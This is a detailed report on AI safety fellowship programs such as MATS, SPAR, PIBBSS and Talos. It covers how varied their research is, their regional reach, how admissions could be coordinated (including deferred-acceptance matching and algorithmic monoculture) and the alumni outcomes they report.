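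The measure depends heavily on how you define the themes. MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort had an effective number of about 3.7 or 3.8, depending on how you divide the 10% of fellows outside the five named subjects. For winter 2027, the seven tracks have an effective number of 3.4, based on the shares of streams in the table. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the range has narrowed, because the 2027 calculation treats all empirical work as one theme. MATS names six areas within that theme, and if they were equally common, the effective number would be 10.7. A funder comparing two years has to use the same themes for both.

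The formula also treats all themes as equally different and equally valuable. Two kinds of interpretability count as two themes, just as interpretability and chip policy do, and a worthless theme raises the number as much as an important one. The measure can show that fellows are concentrated in a few subjects, but someone still has to judge which missing subjects are worth funding.

### Whether separate programs are independent

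Separate programs may still rely on the same people's judgment. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists mentors from Redwood Research and SecureBio, which also have streams at MATS. It also lists mentors who work on cooperation between AI systems, legal tests of AI safety and the strategies of middle-sized countries. If a funder wants Pivotal to widen the range of research, these mentors probably matter more.

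The main funder also influences what mentors can work on. Open Philanthropy (2025) published a guide to 21 areas of technical research it wanted to fund and starred its favorites, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting AI models to ignore their safeguards. It set a high bar for work on conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI and for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and it advised applicants to avoid such areas if they had a choice.

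The guide applied to research grants, not fellowships. But researchers who can't get grants for a subject are less likely to be available to mentor in it. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports MATS and several of the smaller programs. Kidd had already noticed in 2024 that the main funders of technical safety research were moving toward applied work, and he thought PIBBSS needed a wider set of donors for that reason.

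Another commenter on the post about founders saw a similar problem throughout the field. A normal startup learns from its customers, while a safety nonprofit learns mostly from its funders, the AI companies and whatever brings prestige in the Bay Area. The commenter thought the companies largely determined what brings prestige, so two of the three influences may favor the same work.

Suppose a selection committee rejects a certain kind of good but unusual project 80% of the time, so the project has a 20% chance of acceptance. Adding a second committee that has the same rejection rate but judges independently raises the chance that at least one accepts it to 36%, because both reject it 64% of the time. If the second committee always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 20%. If it copies the first committee's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance is 28%.

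So a funder can get some of the benefit even from programs that are only partly independent. To get more, it could fund a program with few MATS advisers on its selection committee and let that committee choose the subjects. It could also ask for examples of mentors and fellows the program accepted after MATS had turned them down. If there are none after several cohorts, the program is probably adding places without adding much variety.

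## Reaching people outside Berkeley and London

Programs that support different kinds of research can still recruit from the same group of people, those who are free to spend a few months in Berkeley or London. Much of the case for new programs is that they could reach people who aren't.

### The argument for aiming at new groups

One fellowship organizer argued in 2026 that the field should prioritize new programs. In the organizer's view, even very fast growth at MATS and Astra would not produce enough researchers to solve the field's main problems, because many capable people would never apply. Some don't want to relocate, some can't work full time or give up a secure income for a few months of stipend, and others read about a fellowship and decide it isn't for them.

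The organizer gave most weight to that last group, because a new program can aim at a particular kind of person. The suggestions included startup founders, consultants, historians, debaters and quantitative traders. Another idea was to create a shared workspace for people who do SPAR far from the main cities.

The organizer was also unsure how many people the existing programs miss. Someone who already worries about catastrophic risks from AI might well apply to a good fellowship even if nobody else there shared their profession. Applicants may also care more about reputation than about fit, which would favor older programs.

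One respondent agreed that more varied fellowships would attract more varied people, but said this doesn't show that the field should focus on new programs. That is right, because an existing program can often reach the same people. For example, founders were on the organizer's list, and MATS already has a track for them. To justify a separate program, its organizer would have to find people who would join it but ignore a new track at MATS.

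Another objection was that the field has too little money for paid jobs, so many newly trained people will lose their skills or leave. This applies just as much to enlarging MATS, and it may be partly out of date. Kairos (2026) says funding is more available than before and argues that the field now has a greater shortage of generalists, such as people who can run projects and organizations, than of researchers. If so, a program for consultants or founders could lead to jobs more easily than another program for people who run experiments.

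Kairos also thinks the most promising people in its programs now start doing useful work within five to nine months. It previously estimated one to three years. For SPAR, the newer estimate may apply only to the top tenth of participants, and the objection is mainly about the rest. Employers told John Teichman that they lacked senior supervisors, and more money doesn't quickly produce them.

### Bringing people to a hub

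The most direct way to reach people elsewhere is to bring them to a hub, a city where many AI safety organizations work. MATS already pays for fellows' travel and housing. According to cleverhack, MATS also sponsors J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors to the United States, and ERA and ARENA cover visa costs for people coming to Britain.

Fellows in a hub get the most contact with others. They may work in the same building as their mentor, get to know dozens of other fellows and meet possible employers over lunch. Meeting employers is worth somewhat less to foreign fellows, because an exchange visa doesn't let them simply stay and take a job. An employer who wants to hire them may have to sponsor a new visa or let them work remotely.

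Paying for travel doesn't help people who can't leave a job or a child for ten weeks. It also doesn't help if the visa comes too late or the embassy refuses it.

### Opening a branch

PIBBSS held its summer 2026 fellowship in London, then scheduled its first winter cohort for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) planned to take about 20 researchers and give each $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. It also offered letters to support short-term visa applications.

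A branch has the parent program's selection process, reputation and contacts among mentors from the start. Its fellows have a cohort around them, but far fewer possible employers nearby than in London. Mentors who live in London or Boston have to supervise by video or fly out.

A branch may reach fewer new people than its location suggests. PIBBSS accepts applicants from every country, and a researcher in Lagos or São Paulo would still have to move to Cape Town for three months. A Cape Town branch helps people who live nearby and people who can get a South African visa more easily than an American or British one, but not people elsewhere who can't leave home.

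### SPAR's remote model

People can take part in SPAR from where they live. The 309 participants in its fall 2025 round were in 55 countries, according to Kairos. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and need no research experience, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, so students and people with jobs can join. They need another source of income, since Kairos' *Head of SPAR* listed stipends in mid-2026 only as something the program might add.

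SPAR has grown quickly since then. It had more than 400 participants in spring 2026, and Kairos expected well over 500 in the next round. But applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, so the acceptance rate probably fell from about one in six to about one in eleven. Kairos says many of the new applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones also rose. Even when a program is remote, a shortage of mentors can still limit how many people it accepts.

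Applicants who know how the selection works may have an advantage. In fall 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. More committed applicants probably apply to more projects, which would explain part of the difference. But one project had 249 applications and another had five, so applying only to the best-known mentors lowers a person's chance of getting in. SPAR's *Advice for applying* explains this, which should help people who have no friends in the field to ask.

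Participants work with their mentor and teammates online, then present their research at a virtual event whose audience includes people from METR, Redwood Research, Constellation and MATS. They can leave with a paper, a reference and some contact with employers. One participant got an AI safety job at Google during the program and thought SPAR had helped. The time that fellows in one building spend together is harder to replace online, and Marius Hobbhahn thought it was important for finding a co-founder.

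Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each case, so the figure is probably an undercount. It is good evidence that these programs lead to some jobs. But it covers all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, and doesn't separate people in Berkeley or London from people elsewhere, so it is weak evidence that the programs reach people whom other programs miss.

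### Local programs on three continents

A local program can offer some in-person contact without making everyone move. Three examples show how much such programs vary:

- AISAR is a part-time research program at the University of Buenos Aires. It grew out of BAISH, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has more than 250 members. Its cohort sizes come from BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, and its grant from Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025).
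- The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship took place in Cape Town from January to April 2026. The nonprofit that ran it gave the cost per fellow in AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.
- The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship held its third round from January to March 2026, with one compulsory day and one optional day a week in person.

| Program | Cohort | Funding | Mentors | Known results |
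|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 6 in 2025, 15 planned next | $77,000 grant | Researchers at the university | Figures for all of BAISH only: at least 5 people in full-time AI safety jobs |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 10 | About $20,500 per fellow, from several donors | Mostly researchers abroad | Research projects; jobs – |
| Sydney AI Safety Fellowship | 5 in the first in-person round | No stipends or housing | – | 3 of the 5 now work in AI safety |

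AISAR is probably the most likely of the three to add mentored research, because its mentors are established researchers at the university and few of them would otherwise have supervised for MATS or LASR Labs. They may have less experience in AI safety than MATS mentors. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus a computing budget (BAISH, 2026). The total is about 520 hours, slightly more than twelve full-time weeks at MATS, and scholars can do it without leaving Buenos Aires.

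Many people in the Argentine community still go on to programs elsewhere. BAISH has helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and courses, including SPAR, MARS and ARENA. *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety*, a Brazilian researcher's map of the region, describes a pipeline that mostly "feeds people outward". The researcher found no university lab in Latin America devoted to technical AI safety. BAISH members publish research, but much of it comes from hackathons and workshops. A funder who wants this research to continue in Argentina may need to pay for jobs there as well as fellowships.

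Cape Town's program was much more international. Its ten fellows came from eight countries, only two of them in Africa, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. If each fellow represents one country, at least six came from outside Africa. All eight mentors the foundation names work at institutions outside Africa. The program accepted only about one applicant in 100, so it was no easier to get into than MATS.

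That doesn't make the fellowship a failure, because giving Africans a way into the field was only one of its aims. Its organizers also wanted a cheaper alternative to British and American cities and an option for people who face strict visa rules. The fellowship also gave local researchers some contact with the fellows. In March, AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop where researchers shared their work. But a funder whose main aim is to train Africans might prefer the *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, which selects Africans and for which the ILINA Program sought a $12,000 stipend per fellow.

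Cape Town's organizers first had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because they considered six too few for a useful network. Sydney's first in-person round had only five fellows. Three of them now work in AI safety, and a fourth co-founded an organization working on existential risk. Five people are too few to prove much, but the round shows that several members of a very small cohort can stay in the field.

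The Sydney organizers also tried an entirely online format in their second round. They judged that round much less effective than the first, although several participants now work in AI safety. This is their impression of two small groups, but they ran both and then went back to meeting in person. The current program keeps costs low by having fellows pay for their own housing, and it can't help with visas, so it suits people who already live in or near Sydney and can support themselves.

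### Why local programs close

Two of Latin America's best-known programs, the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City and the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp, have closed. The ITAM fellowship paid mentors $1,000 each and let them work remotely, so it didn't have to find them all in Mexico. Condor Camp also ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. According to a report on Manifund, a site where projects raise donations, a third of the participants applied to entry-level programs and two (8%) reached later stages. Participants also started AI safety groups at two South African universities, which could continue after the camp.

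The Latin American map describes a field with few senior people, no permanent institutions and only one or two main funders. Local events depend heavily on volunteers. AI Safety México ran a hackathon in Mérida and Guadalajara at the same time, which reached people a single event would have missed but took more work to organize. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, written by the organizer of a similar event in Colombia, reports that a part-time volunteer could not keep a community going between events.

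This work can be cheap to staff. BAISH has 16 volunteers, and its directors donated the money for its few part-time staff. BAISH estimated that a full-time community lead and a part-time operations lead would cost $27,000 for six months, about two-thirds of what MATS asks for one more fellow. A funder could keep several local groups running for the price of a small cohort in Berkeley, though the money would pay for introducing people to the field, not for finished research.

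### When the city is part of the training

In policy work, being in the right city can be part of a fellow's training. The Talos Fellowship in European AI policy starts with an eight-week online reading group, then a week in Brussels. The strongest fellows go on to paid placements at think tanks, governments or international organizations. The placements last four to six months, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that hosts some of the fellows.

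The week in Brussels introduces fellows to people they may later work with. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes hearing from staff of the EU AI Office and of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. Fellows also practiced pitching a policy and spent an evening in the square where many EU staff go for drinks. A fellowship in Berkeley could teach the EU's procedures, but it would have trouble introducing fellows to EU officials.

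Talos brings people to Brussels only for the parts of its programmes that need to happen there. Its *AI Policy Leaders Programme*, for mid-career professionals, starts with an online bootcamp that people can do alongside a full-time job, then brings them to Brussels. This reaches people who could spare a week but not three months. According to the Talos Network, €1,000 pays for one fellow's place at the Brussels summit, and €20,000 pays for a six-month junior placement.

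Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into work on advanced AI policy and safety. A funder should ask whether this includes any placements that Talos paid for. The 70% figure also doesn't show whether Talos fellows reduce the risks from AI more than the people employers would have hired instead, a harder question that one reader raised.

Location also affects whose money a program can use. Most of Talos's budget has come from Coefficient Giving, and Talos says some European institutions hesitate to accept staff whose funding comes entirely from one American donor. It therefore sought €200,000 from other sources. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000, which adds a second donor, but that donor is also American. A Brussels branch of MATS would probably face the same difficulty, which is a good argument for a separate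 European program with its own donors.

American policy fellows get similar advantages in Washington. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes fellows choosing their own research projects while meeting a network of experts. Running a fellowship in a second capital adds contacts that GovAI can't provide in London, even if the supervision and research stay much the same.

Singapore's first AI safety fellowship aims to build relationships that could help countries cooperate on AI safety. Such relationships may be easier to form in Singapore than in California. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* lists mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, the National University of Singapore and Oxford. Fellows have to relocate, so the program doesn't help people who can't move. It was due to finish on December 4, 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether the relationships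 will last.

### How to check that reach is real

A fellowship can draw people from many countries even if most of them had other options. A funder can ask each fellow about those options, preferably anonymously and at the start of the program, because people who have just enjoyed a fellowship may be too ready to say it was their only chance.

- Did you apply to other programs, and did any of them offer you a place? Someone with another offer gained a choice. Someone whom other programs rejected gained another chance, which a larger MATS might also have provided.
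- Could you have moved to Berkeley or London for three months with your costs paid? If not, what would have stopped you? A visa refusal, a job and a sick parent call for different solutions, and a funder should separate all of them from a mild preference for staying home.
- Where are you working a year later? The useful categories are a local AI safety job, a remote job for an organization elsewhere, a job abroad and no AI safety job.

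Suppose, as an invented example, that a regional program has 20 fellows.

| Applications to other programs | Could have moved to a hub | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Had another offer | Yes | 4 |
| Applied but had no offer | Yes | 5 |
| Never applied | Yes | 4 |
| Never applied | No | 7 |

Eleven fellows had never applied anywhere else. Four of them could have moved, and better advertising by MATS might have reached them. Only the other seven needed a program close to home or online. At Cape Town's $20,500 per fellow, the program would cost $410,000, or about $58,600 for each of those seven. If the funder counts all 16 fellows who had no other offer, the cost is about $25,600 each.

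Neither figure shows how many of the places are additional, since that depends on the mentors.

Fellows may also misjudge whether they could have moved. A program could test this by offering some accepted applicants a choice between a local place and a funded place in a hub, with visa help. If most choose the hub, paying for travel may be a simpler way for the funder to reach them. If most stay, their answers that they couldn't move become more believable.

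Each program needs its own standard for judging the jobs its fellows take. A fellow from Buenos Aires who takes a job in London is a success if the funder wants more people in AI safety, but a loss if it wants a research community in Argentina. For Talos, a job in Brussels counts as local even if the fellow grew up in Lisbon. The funder should choose the aim before the first cohort starts, because otherwise the organizer will be able to call almost any result a success.

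## How organizers can coordinate

Every separate program adds its own form, tests and deadlines, and its reviewers often read applications that another program has already read. Organizers can cut some of this work while keeping their programs separate. But if they also start making the same decisions about applicants, they lose one benefit of having several programs, which is that someone wrongly rejected by one can still get into another.

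### What programs already share

In a recent admissions round, applicants to Astra could submit the coding-test score and references they had already given MATS. This arrangement may have been temporary. Constellation's call for applications to the Astra cohort that started in September 2026 lists a coding test and a reference check as the second stage, but doesn't mention MATS.

Reusing references may save more valuable time than reusing the test, because many referees are senior researchers, whom the field is short of. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter. If MATS contacted two referees for each of the 804 people who reached its last stage in summer 2026, and each form took 15 minutes, referees would have spent about 400 hours on that cohort.

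Constellation is involved in admissions for three fellowships. It runs Astra and manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, and OpenAI (2026) gives a Constellation address for questions about applying to its fellowship. When people apply to Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation adds them to a pool of candidates for its future work on AI strategy. Constellation could probably introduce one form for all three fellowships more easily than three unconnected organizations could.

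Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* offers reviewers $50 to $100 an hour to help assess more than 10,000 applications for AI safety organizations. At 15 minutes per application, reviewing 10,000 would cost $125,000 to $250,000.

Some programs also share advisers. Kidd, now chief executive of MATS, advises Pivotal and sits on the boards of LISA and Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organizations. Two programs with a shared contact like Kidd can arrange a trial quickly, but a new program in Buenos Aires or Cape Town may not know whom to ask.

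The closest thing organizers have to a joint calendar is a public directory. AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* introduced one in 2023, partly so that organizers could plan around each other's events. In 2026, *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* described a redesigned directory with separate lists of upcoming and recurring programs, including how hard they are to get into and what they cost or pay. Organizers can use it to spot conflicting dates, but they don't have to change their deadlines.

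The independent fellowships don't seem to have a common application or central matching system yet. A database that would let programs look up each other's applicants was reportedly in development in September 2026.

### When deadlines clash

One MATS fellow applied from South Africa to seven programs in 2025 and got several rejections before MATS made an offer in November. Second-round deadlines fell on the same weekends, and a week was enough time to complete one program's second round but not several. Each program also reviewed the same applicants from scratch.

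When application deadlines coincide, good applicants have to rush, which makes them look worse. The fellow also expected the best applicants to skip the less prestigious program, so a small program that shares a deadline with MATS has more to lose than MATS does.

The fellow's main suggestion was to leave two weekends between inviting people to a round and closing it. Programs could also publish their mentors early, since an applicant who spends 20 minutes on each of ten mentors needs more than three hours before writing anything. And they could say at the start how many rounds there will be and roughly when. Without these steps, programs favor people with plenty of free time over people with jobs.

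The dates below, for programs that recruited in 2026, come from the autumn and winter pages of ERA, Pivotal, Constellation, OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS.

| Program | Application deadline | Decisions | Program dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | April 12 | – | July 6 to September 11 |
| Pivotal | May 3 | By May 22 | June 29 to August 28 |
| Astra, strategy and governance | May 3 | – | September to February |
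| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | May 3 | By July 25 | September 14 to February 5 |
| MATS, autumn | June 7 | – | September 28 to December 4 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | September 6 | Early to mid-November | January 19 to April 10 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Rolling | – | Four months, several cohorts a year |

Three programs had the same application deadline. That does little harm if the first form is short, and Astra's strategy form takes about 30 minutes. The decision dates are a bigger problem. OpenAI promised answers by July 25, almost four weeks after Pivotal's program had started, so an applicant might have had to accept or refuse Pivotal's offer before hearing from OpenAI. But the two programs didn't overlap, so someone with both offers could have done one after the other.

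### Letters of recommendation for near misses

Rejection letters often tell people that their application was impressive. The same MATS fellow proposed that programs back this up by giving strong but unsuccessful applicants a letter of recommendation to use elsewhere. The letter would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the program had no place for them, and suggest that other programs fast-track their application. The program would attach the applicant's answers to its questions.

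A letter like this is useful because the program that signs it risks its reputation. If MATS recommended weak people, LASR Labs would soon stop reading its letters. So MATS should write letters only for people it would have been happy to accept.

The fellow thought only the big programs, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic Fellows, could start this practice. They turn away more strong applicants than other programs do, and other programs know and respect their standards. A small program that went first would spend time writing letters that few other programs recognized, and it would get none in return. Each program would rather receive letters than write them, so several may need to agree to start in the same round.

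Kidd likes the idea of giving rejected applicants tailored advice but calls it "really expensive". The time required depends on how many people get a letter. Spending half an hour on each of the roughly 2,000 people whom MATS neither accepted nor put on its waiting list in summer 2026 would take about 1,000 hours. Doing the same for the 63 people on the waiting list would take about 32 hours, and mentors had already reviewed them closely enough to rank them.

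Timing the letters is harder. MATS needs its waiting list until its fellows have confirmed, so it has a reason to hold the letters back until other programs have filled their places. It could instead give everyone on the list a letter immediately and accept that a few will take other offers. That would be better for the field than having 63 good applicants wait for a handful of vacancies.

Applicants should receive the letter themselves and decide where to send it. This avoids most of the privacy problems of a shared database and lets applicants start fresh if they prefer. Programs would also have to avoid treating a missing letter as a bad sign, since most good applicants won't have one.

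### Rejection letters that direct people elsewhere

Most rejected applicants won't deserve a recommendation, but a program can still tell them where to go next. An organizer at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub collected rejection letters from 26 organizations. Almost all told applicants to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. This advice is frustrating for applicants who have already finished those courses.

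The organizer proposed sorting rejected applicants by why they didn't get in. Those who came close should hear that, those who need more experience should hear about an easier program, and those who applied to a technical program but are better suited to policy should hear about a policy one. At a minimum, every program would have one rejection letter for near misses and another for people who need much more training.

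Some programs already do more than this. ML4Good, which runs short technical and governance courses, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon, which places people in American policy jobs, invites its best unsuccessful applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists that employers can use.

Writing templates takes a few days, once, and a program can copy another's. Sorting applicants correctly takes longer. Reviewers may not be able to tell from one application where else the applicant would fit, especially if it was written to suit their program. The organizer also doubted that programs would trust each other enough to accept direct referrals. A program could easily test whether referrals deserve that trust by tracking how applicants referred to it do in interviews compared with everyone else.

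### Options from least to most binding

| Option | What a program gives up | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published dates | Freedom to change its plans late | Organizers, who have to plan earlier |
| Shared tests and references | Some choice over what to test | The program that runs the test |
| Referrals | Exclusive access to its near misses | The program that writes the letters |
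| One form | Its own first-round questions | Whoever builds the form, and reviewers if more people apply |
| Common offer dates | The chance to secure people early | Smaller and less prestigious programs |
| Central matching | Control over its final offers | Whoever runs the match, and programs that have to change their schedules |

Programs can start by publishing their dates in a shared list, which requires no further agreement. Sharing a test also works with only two programs. The program that runs the test pays for it, but others could contribute a fee for each score they use.

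A common form for all programs would save applicants less time than it seems. The applicant who spent about 60 hours on seven programs spent roughly 13 of them on six programs' general forms. Replacing those six with one four-hour form would have saved less than the nine-hour difference, because the applicant was already reusing answers from MATS. Most of the time went to work tests and questions about particular projects, which a common form can't replace.

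A common form also makes it easy to apply everywhere, which could leave every program with more applications to read. Some hiring managers like the effort an application takes because it shows who really wants the position. Others reply that determined people apply to a dozen places anyway. Programs could limit how many programs each person may apply to, as British universities do. Anthropic already asks people to apply to only one of its safety and security fellowships.

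A more modest version is a short pre-application that screens out only people with almost no chance of getting into any program. In an online discussion, a staff member at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative said it had been considering something similar. Another participant suggested running the pre-application alongside the normal process for one round. Each program could then look for a cutoff score that would have removed many applicants but almost none of those it accepted. If no such score exists, the programs should drop the idea.

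With common offer dates, programs can make offers at any time, but applicants don't have to answer before an agreed day. Many American graduate schools follow a similar rule, with April 15 as the date. Applicants can then compare their offers, and programs get most of their refusals at once. Programs also need a second date for people on waiting lists, because each refusal opens a place that someone from another program may want.

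A common reply date puts smaller programs at a disadvantage. An early offer with a short deadline is one of the few ways ERA or LASR Labs can secure someone who might also get into MATS. If applicants answer all their offers on the same day, MATS wins more of those people. A funder who wants common dates may have to offer the smaller programs something in return, such as money for a longer extension.

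Programs should get legal advice before coordinating on anything beyond application dates and forms. American universities have faced an antitrust case for agreeing on financial aid, so fellowships should not agree on stipends or divide applicants among themselves.

### How central matching works

In a central match, applicants rank programs, programs rank applicants, and an algorithm assigns applicants to programs. The standard method is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). The invented example below has three applicants and three programs with one place each.

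| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Berkeley | London | Cambridge |
| Ben | Berkeley | Cambridge | London |
| Cho | London | Berkeley | Cambridge |
| Berkeley program | Cho | Ben | Ana |
| London program | Ana | Cho | Ben |
| Cambridge program | Ben | Ana | Cho |

1. Everyone applies to their first choice. Berkeley gets Ana and Ben, keeps Ben for now and rejects Ana. London keeps Cho for now.
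2. Ana applies to London, which prefers Ana to Cho. London keeps Ana and rejects Cho.
3. Cho applies to Berkeley, which prefers Cho to Ben. Berkeley keeps Cho and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Cambridge, which has nobody yet and keeps Ben. Nobody is left without a place, so all three matches become final.

Ana goes to London, Ben to Cambridge and Cho to Berkeley. The result is *stable*, meaning that no applicant and program would both rather have each other than the matches they got. Ana would prefer Berkeley, for example, but Berkeley prefers Cho to her.

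The method works because programs don't commit until the end. If Berkeley had made Ben a final offer in the first step, Cho would have ended up in Cambridge after losing the London place to Ana. Cho and Berkeley would then both have wanted to break their agreements and match with each other.

The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that American hospitals had been using an equivalent method to hire new doctors since the early 1950s. Before that, hospitals competed by making offers earlier and earlier, until some students were accepting jobs about two years before graduating. Roth later compared regional matching schemes for doctors in Britain. Stable schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff lasted, while Birmingham and Newcastle abandoned unstable ones. Two small unstable schemes survived, however.

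Roth also proved that when applicants propose, as in the example, none of them can get a better place by lying about their preferences, though programs sometimes can. Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American match so that it starts with applicants' choices, and hospitals have used that version since 1998.

MATS already runs a match inside its own program. Streams rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and MATS sends each successful applicant a single offer. In 2024, before MATS centralized its review, five mentors accepted one applicant, who then chose a different opportunity, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. With a single offer, only one stream has to find a replacement when an applicant declines.

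### Why fellowships are harder to match than hospitals

New doctors in the United States mostly start in the summer and take one job. Fellowships start throughout the year and last from nine weeks to five months or more, so an applicant might want to do Pivotal in summer and Astra in autumn. A match that gave each applicant only one place would rule this out. Separate summer and autumn matches would allow it, but an applicant's choices in one might depend on the result of the other.

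Differences in pay are easier to handle. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, more than twice MATS's stipend, but MATS also covers housing and meals. Applicants can take these differences into account when they rank the programs, as long as each program fixes its terms in advance. They can also leave out programs they can't attend. For example, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows.

Matching is harder when preferences involve groups. Roth showed that when couples want jobs near each other, there may be no stable match. Two people who hope to start an organization together pose a similar problem, and a mentor who wants one programmer and one theorist can't express that in a simple ranking of applicants. LASR Labs avoids some of these problems by forming its teams after admission.

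A match also fails if an important program leaves it. American doctors need a residency to practice independently, so they have good reason to take part in the medical match, and Congress protected it from antitrust claims in 2004 after a lawsuit. AI safety fellowships have neither advantage. An AI company that recruits throughout the year could hire someone before the match took place.

With fewer than ten large fellowships, common offer dates would probably achieve most of what a match could, with much less work. Organizers who want to try a match could sensibly start with three or four London and Cambridge programs that have similar summer dates.

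### The case against one shared screen

Organizers can share dates without affecting who gets in, but sharing a screening process changes who gets in and can leave programs with weaker fellows, even if the shared process is better than any program's own.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that hire one person each, in turn, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgment. If both use the algorithm, the second firm usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it gets its favorite of those who remain. That person may be better than the algorithm's second choice, because the second firm judged the candidates independently.

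Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that can each hire using the same algorithm or their own judgment. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This happens when the algorithm is only moderately more accurate than the firms' own judgment. An algorithm that was almost always right would still improve hiring. No test for selecting fellows is close to that accurate, so fellowships that share a test could have the same problem.

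Several programs that screen independently miss far fewer strong candidates than a single program would, but they also let in more weak ones. Suppose a strong candidate passes any one screen 30% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time. With five independent screens, a strong candidate has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least one, and a weak candidate has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵). A strong candidate is six times as likely as a weak one to pass a single screen, but only about 3.7 times as likely to pass at least one of five.

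Now suppose 100 strong and 900 weak candidates apply to all five programs.

| Rule | Strong people who pass | Weak people who pass | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared screen | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| At least one of five independent screens | 83 | 204 | 29% |
| At least two of five independent screens | 47 | 20 | 70% |

The last rule finds 17 more strong people than the shared screen and lets through 25 fewer weak ones, because two separate reviewers rarely make the same mistake about a weak candidate. It requires programs to review people independently and then compare results, so it saves no reviewing time.

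In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people exaggerate the dangers of relying on a single algorithm, but accept that several independent ones contain more information. Combining those into one score can work at least as well as keeping them separate, and often better, though they aren't sure organizations could do this in practice.

They also argue that a shared screen doesn't shut more people out, despite the common worry that it does. If the number of places is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way, although they may be different people. This holds for fellowships that fill every place. But if programs would rather leave places empty than lower their standards, a shared screen could reduce the number who get in.

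*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million job applicants screened by one company's algorithms. Of those who applied to 10 positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all 10, which is more than chance would predict. So people do get repeated rejections from related screens. These were ordinary employers, and the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected people would have been good at the jobs.

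In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), a shared screen leads to weaker selection but gives more applicants their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of sending many applications, which would help someone who has time for only two. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it modeled. But programs that use the same ranking may all pursue the same few people, a kind of congestion that *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines.

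MATS's experience doesn't yet show whether central review improves selection. MATS added some central review for its winter 2026 cohort. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors rated 40% of those fellows at least 8 out of 10, up from 25% in the cohort before. But that share had ranged from 22% to 33% in earlier cohorts, and the average rating hardly changed. MATS had no mentor ratings yet for summer 2026, its first cohort with fully central review.

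Separate screens may also be less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. MATS uses AI models to grade applications, and if four other programs did the same, an applicant whom one model undervalued could fail all five screens. Using models from different companies might not fix this. Having people read a random sample of the rejected applications would at least show what the models miss.

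Astra and MATS shared a coding test whose scores did not predict MATS mentors' later ratings. If every program had used the test as a cut-off, they would all have rejected the same people for a reason that may have little to do with research. Astra and MATS limited the damage by making their own admissions decisions.

Programs can therefore share facts, such as references and test answers, more safely than scores or rejections. If they want to compare scores, each should finish its own review first. A letter of recommendation is safer still, because it can only improve an applicant's chance of a second look.

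## How to tell whether an added program helped

Programs that share references and test answers could also share records of what their applicants went on to do. For now, funders mostly have to judge a program by the figures it publishes about itself.

### What programs report about their alumni

Most of these figures appear in calls for applications. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of the program's more than 200 fellows, with their employers, instead of giving a rate.

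| Program | Claim | Group | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| Constellation's Astra | 80% | First cohort | Getting a full-time AI safety role |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts | Having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joining Anthropic full-time to work on safety |
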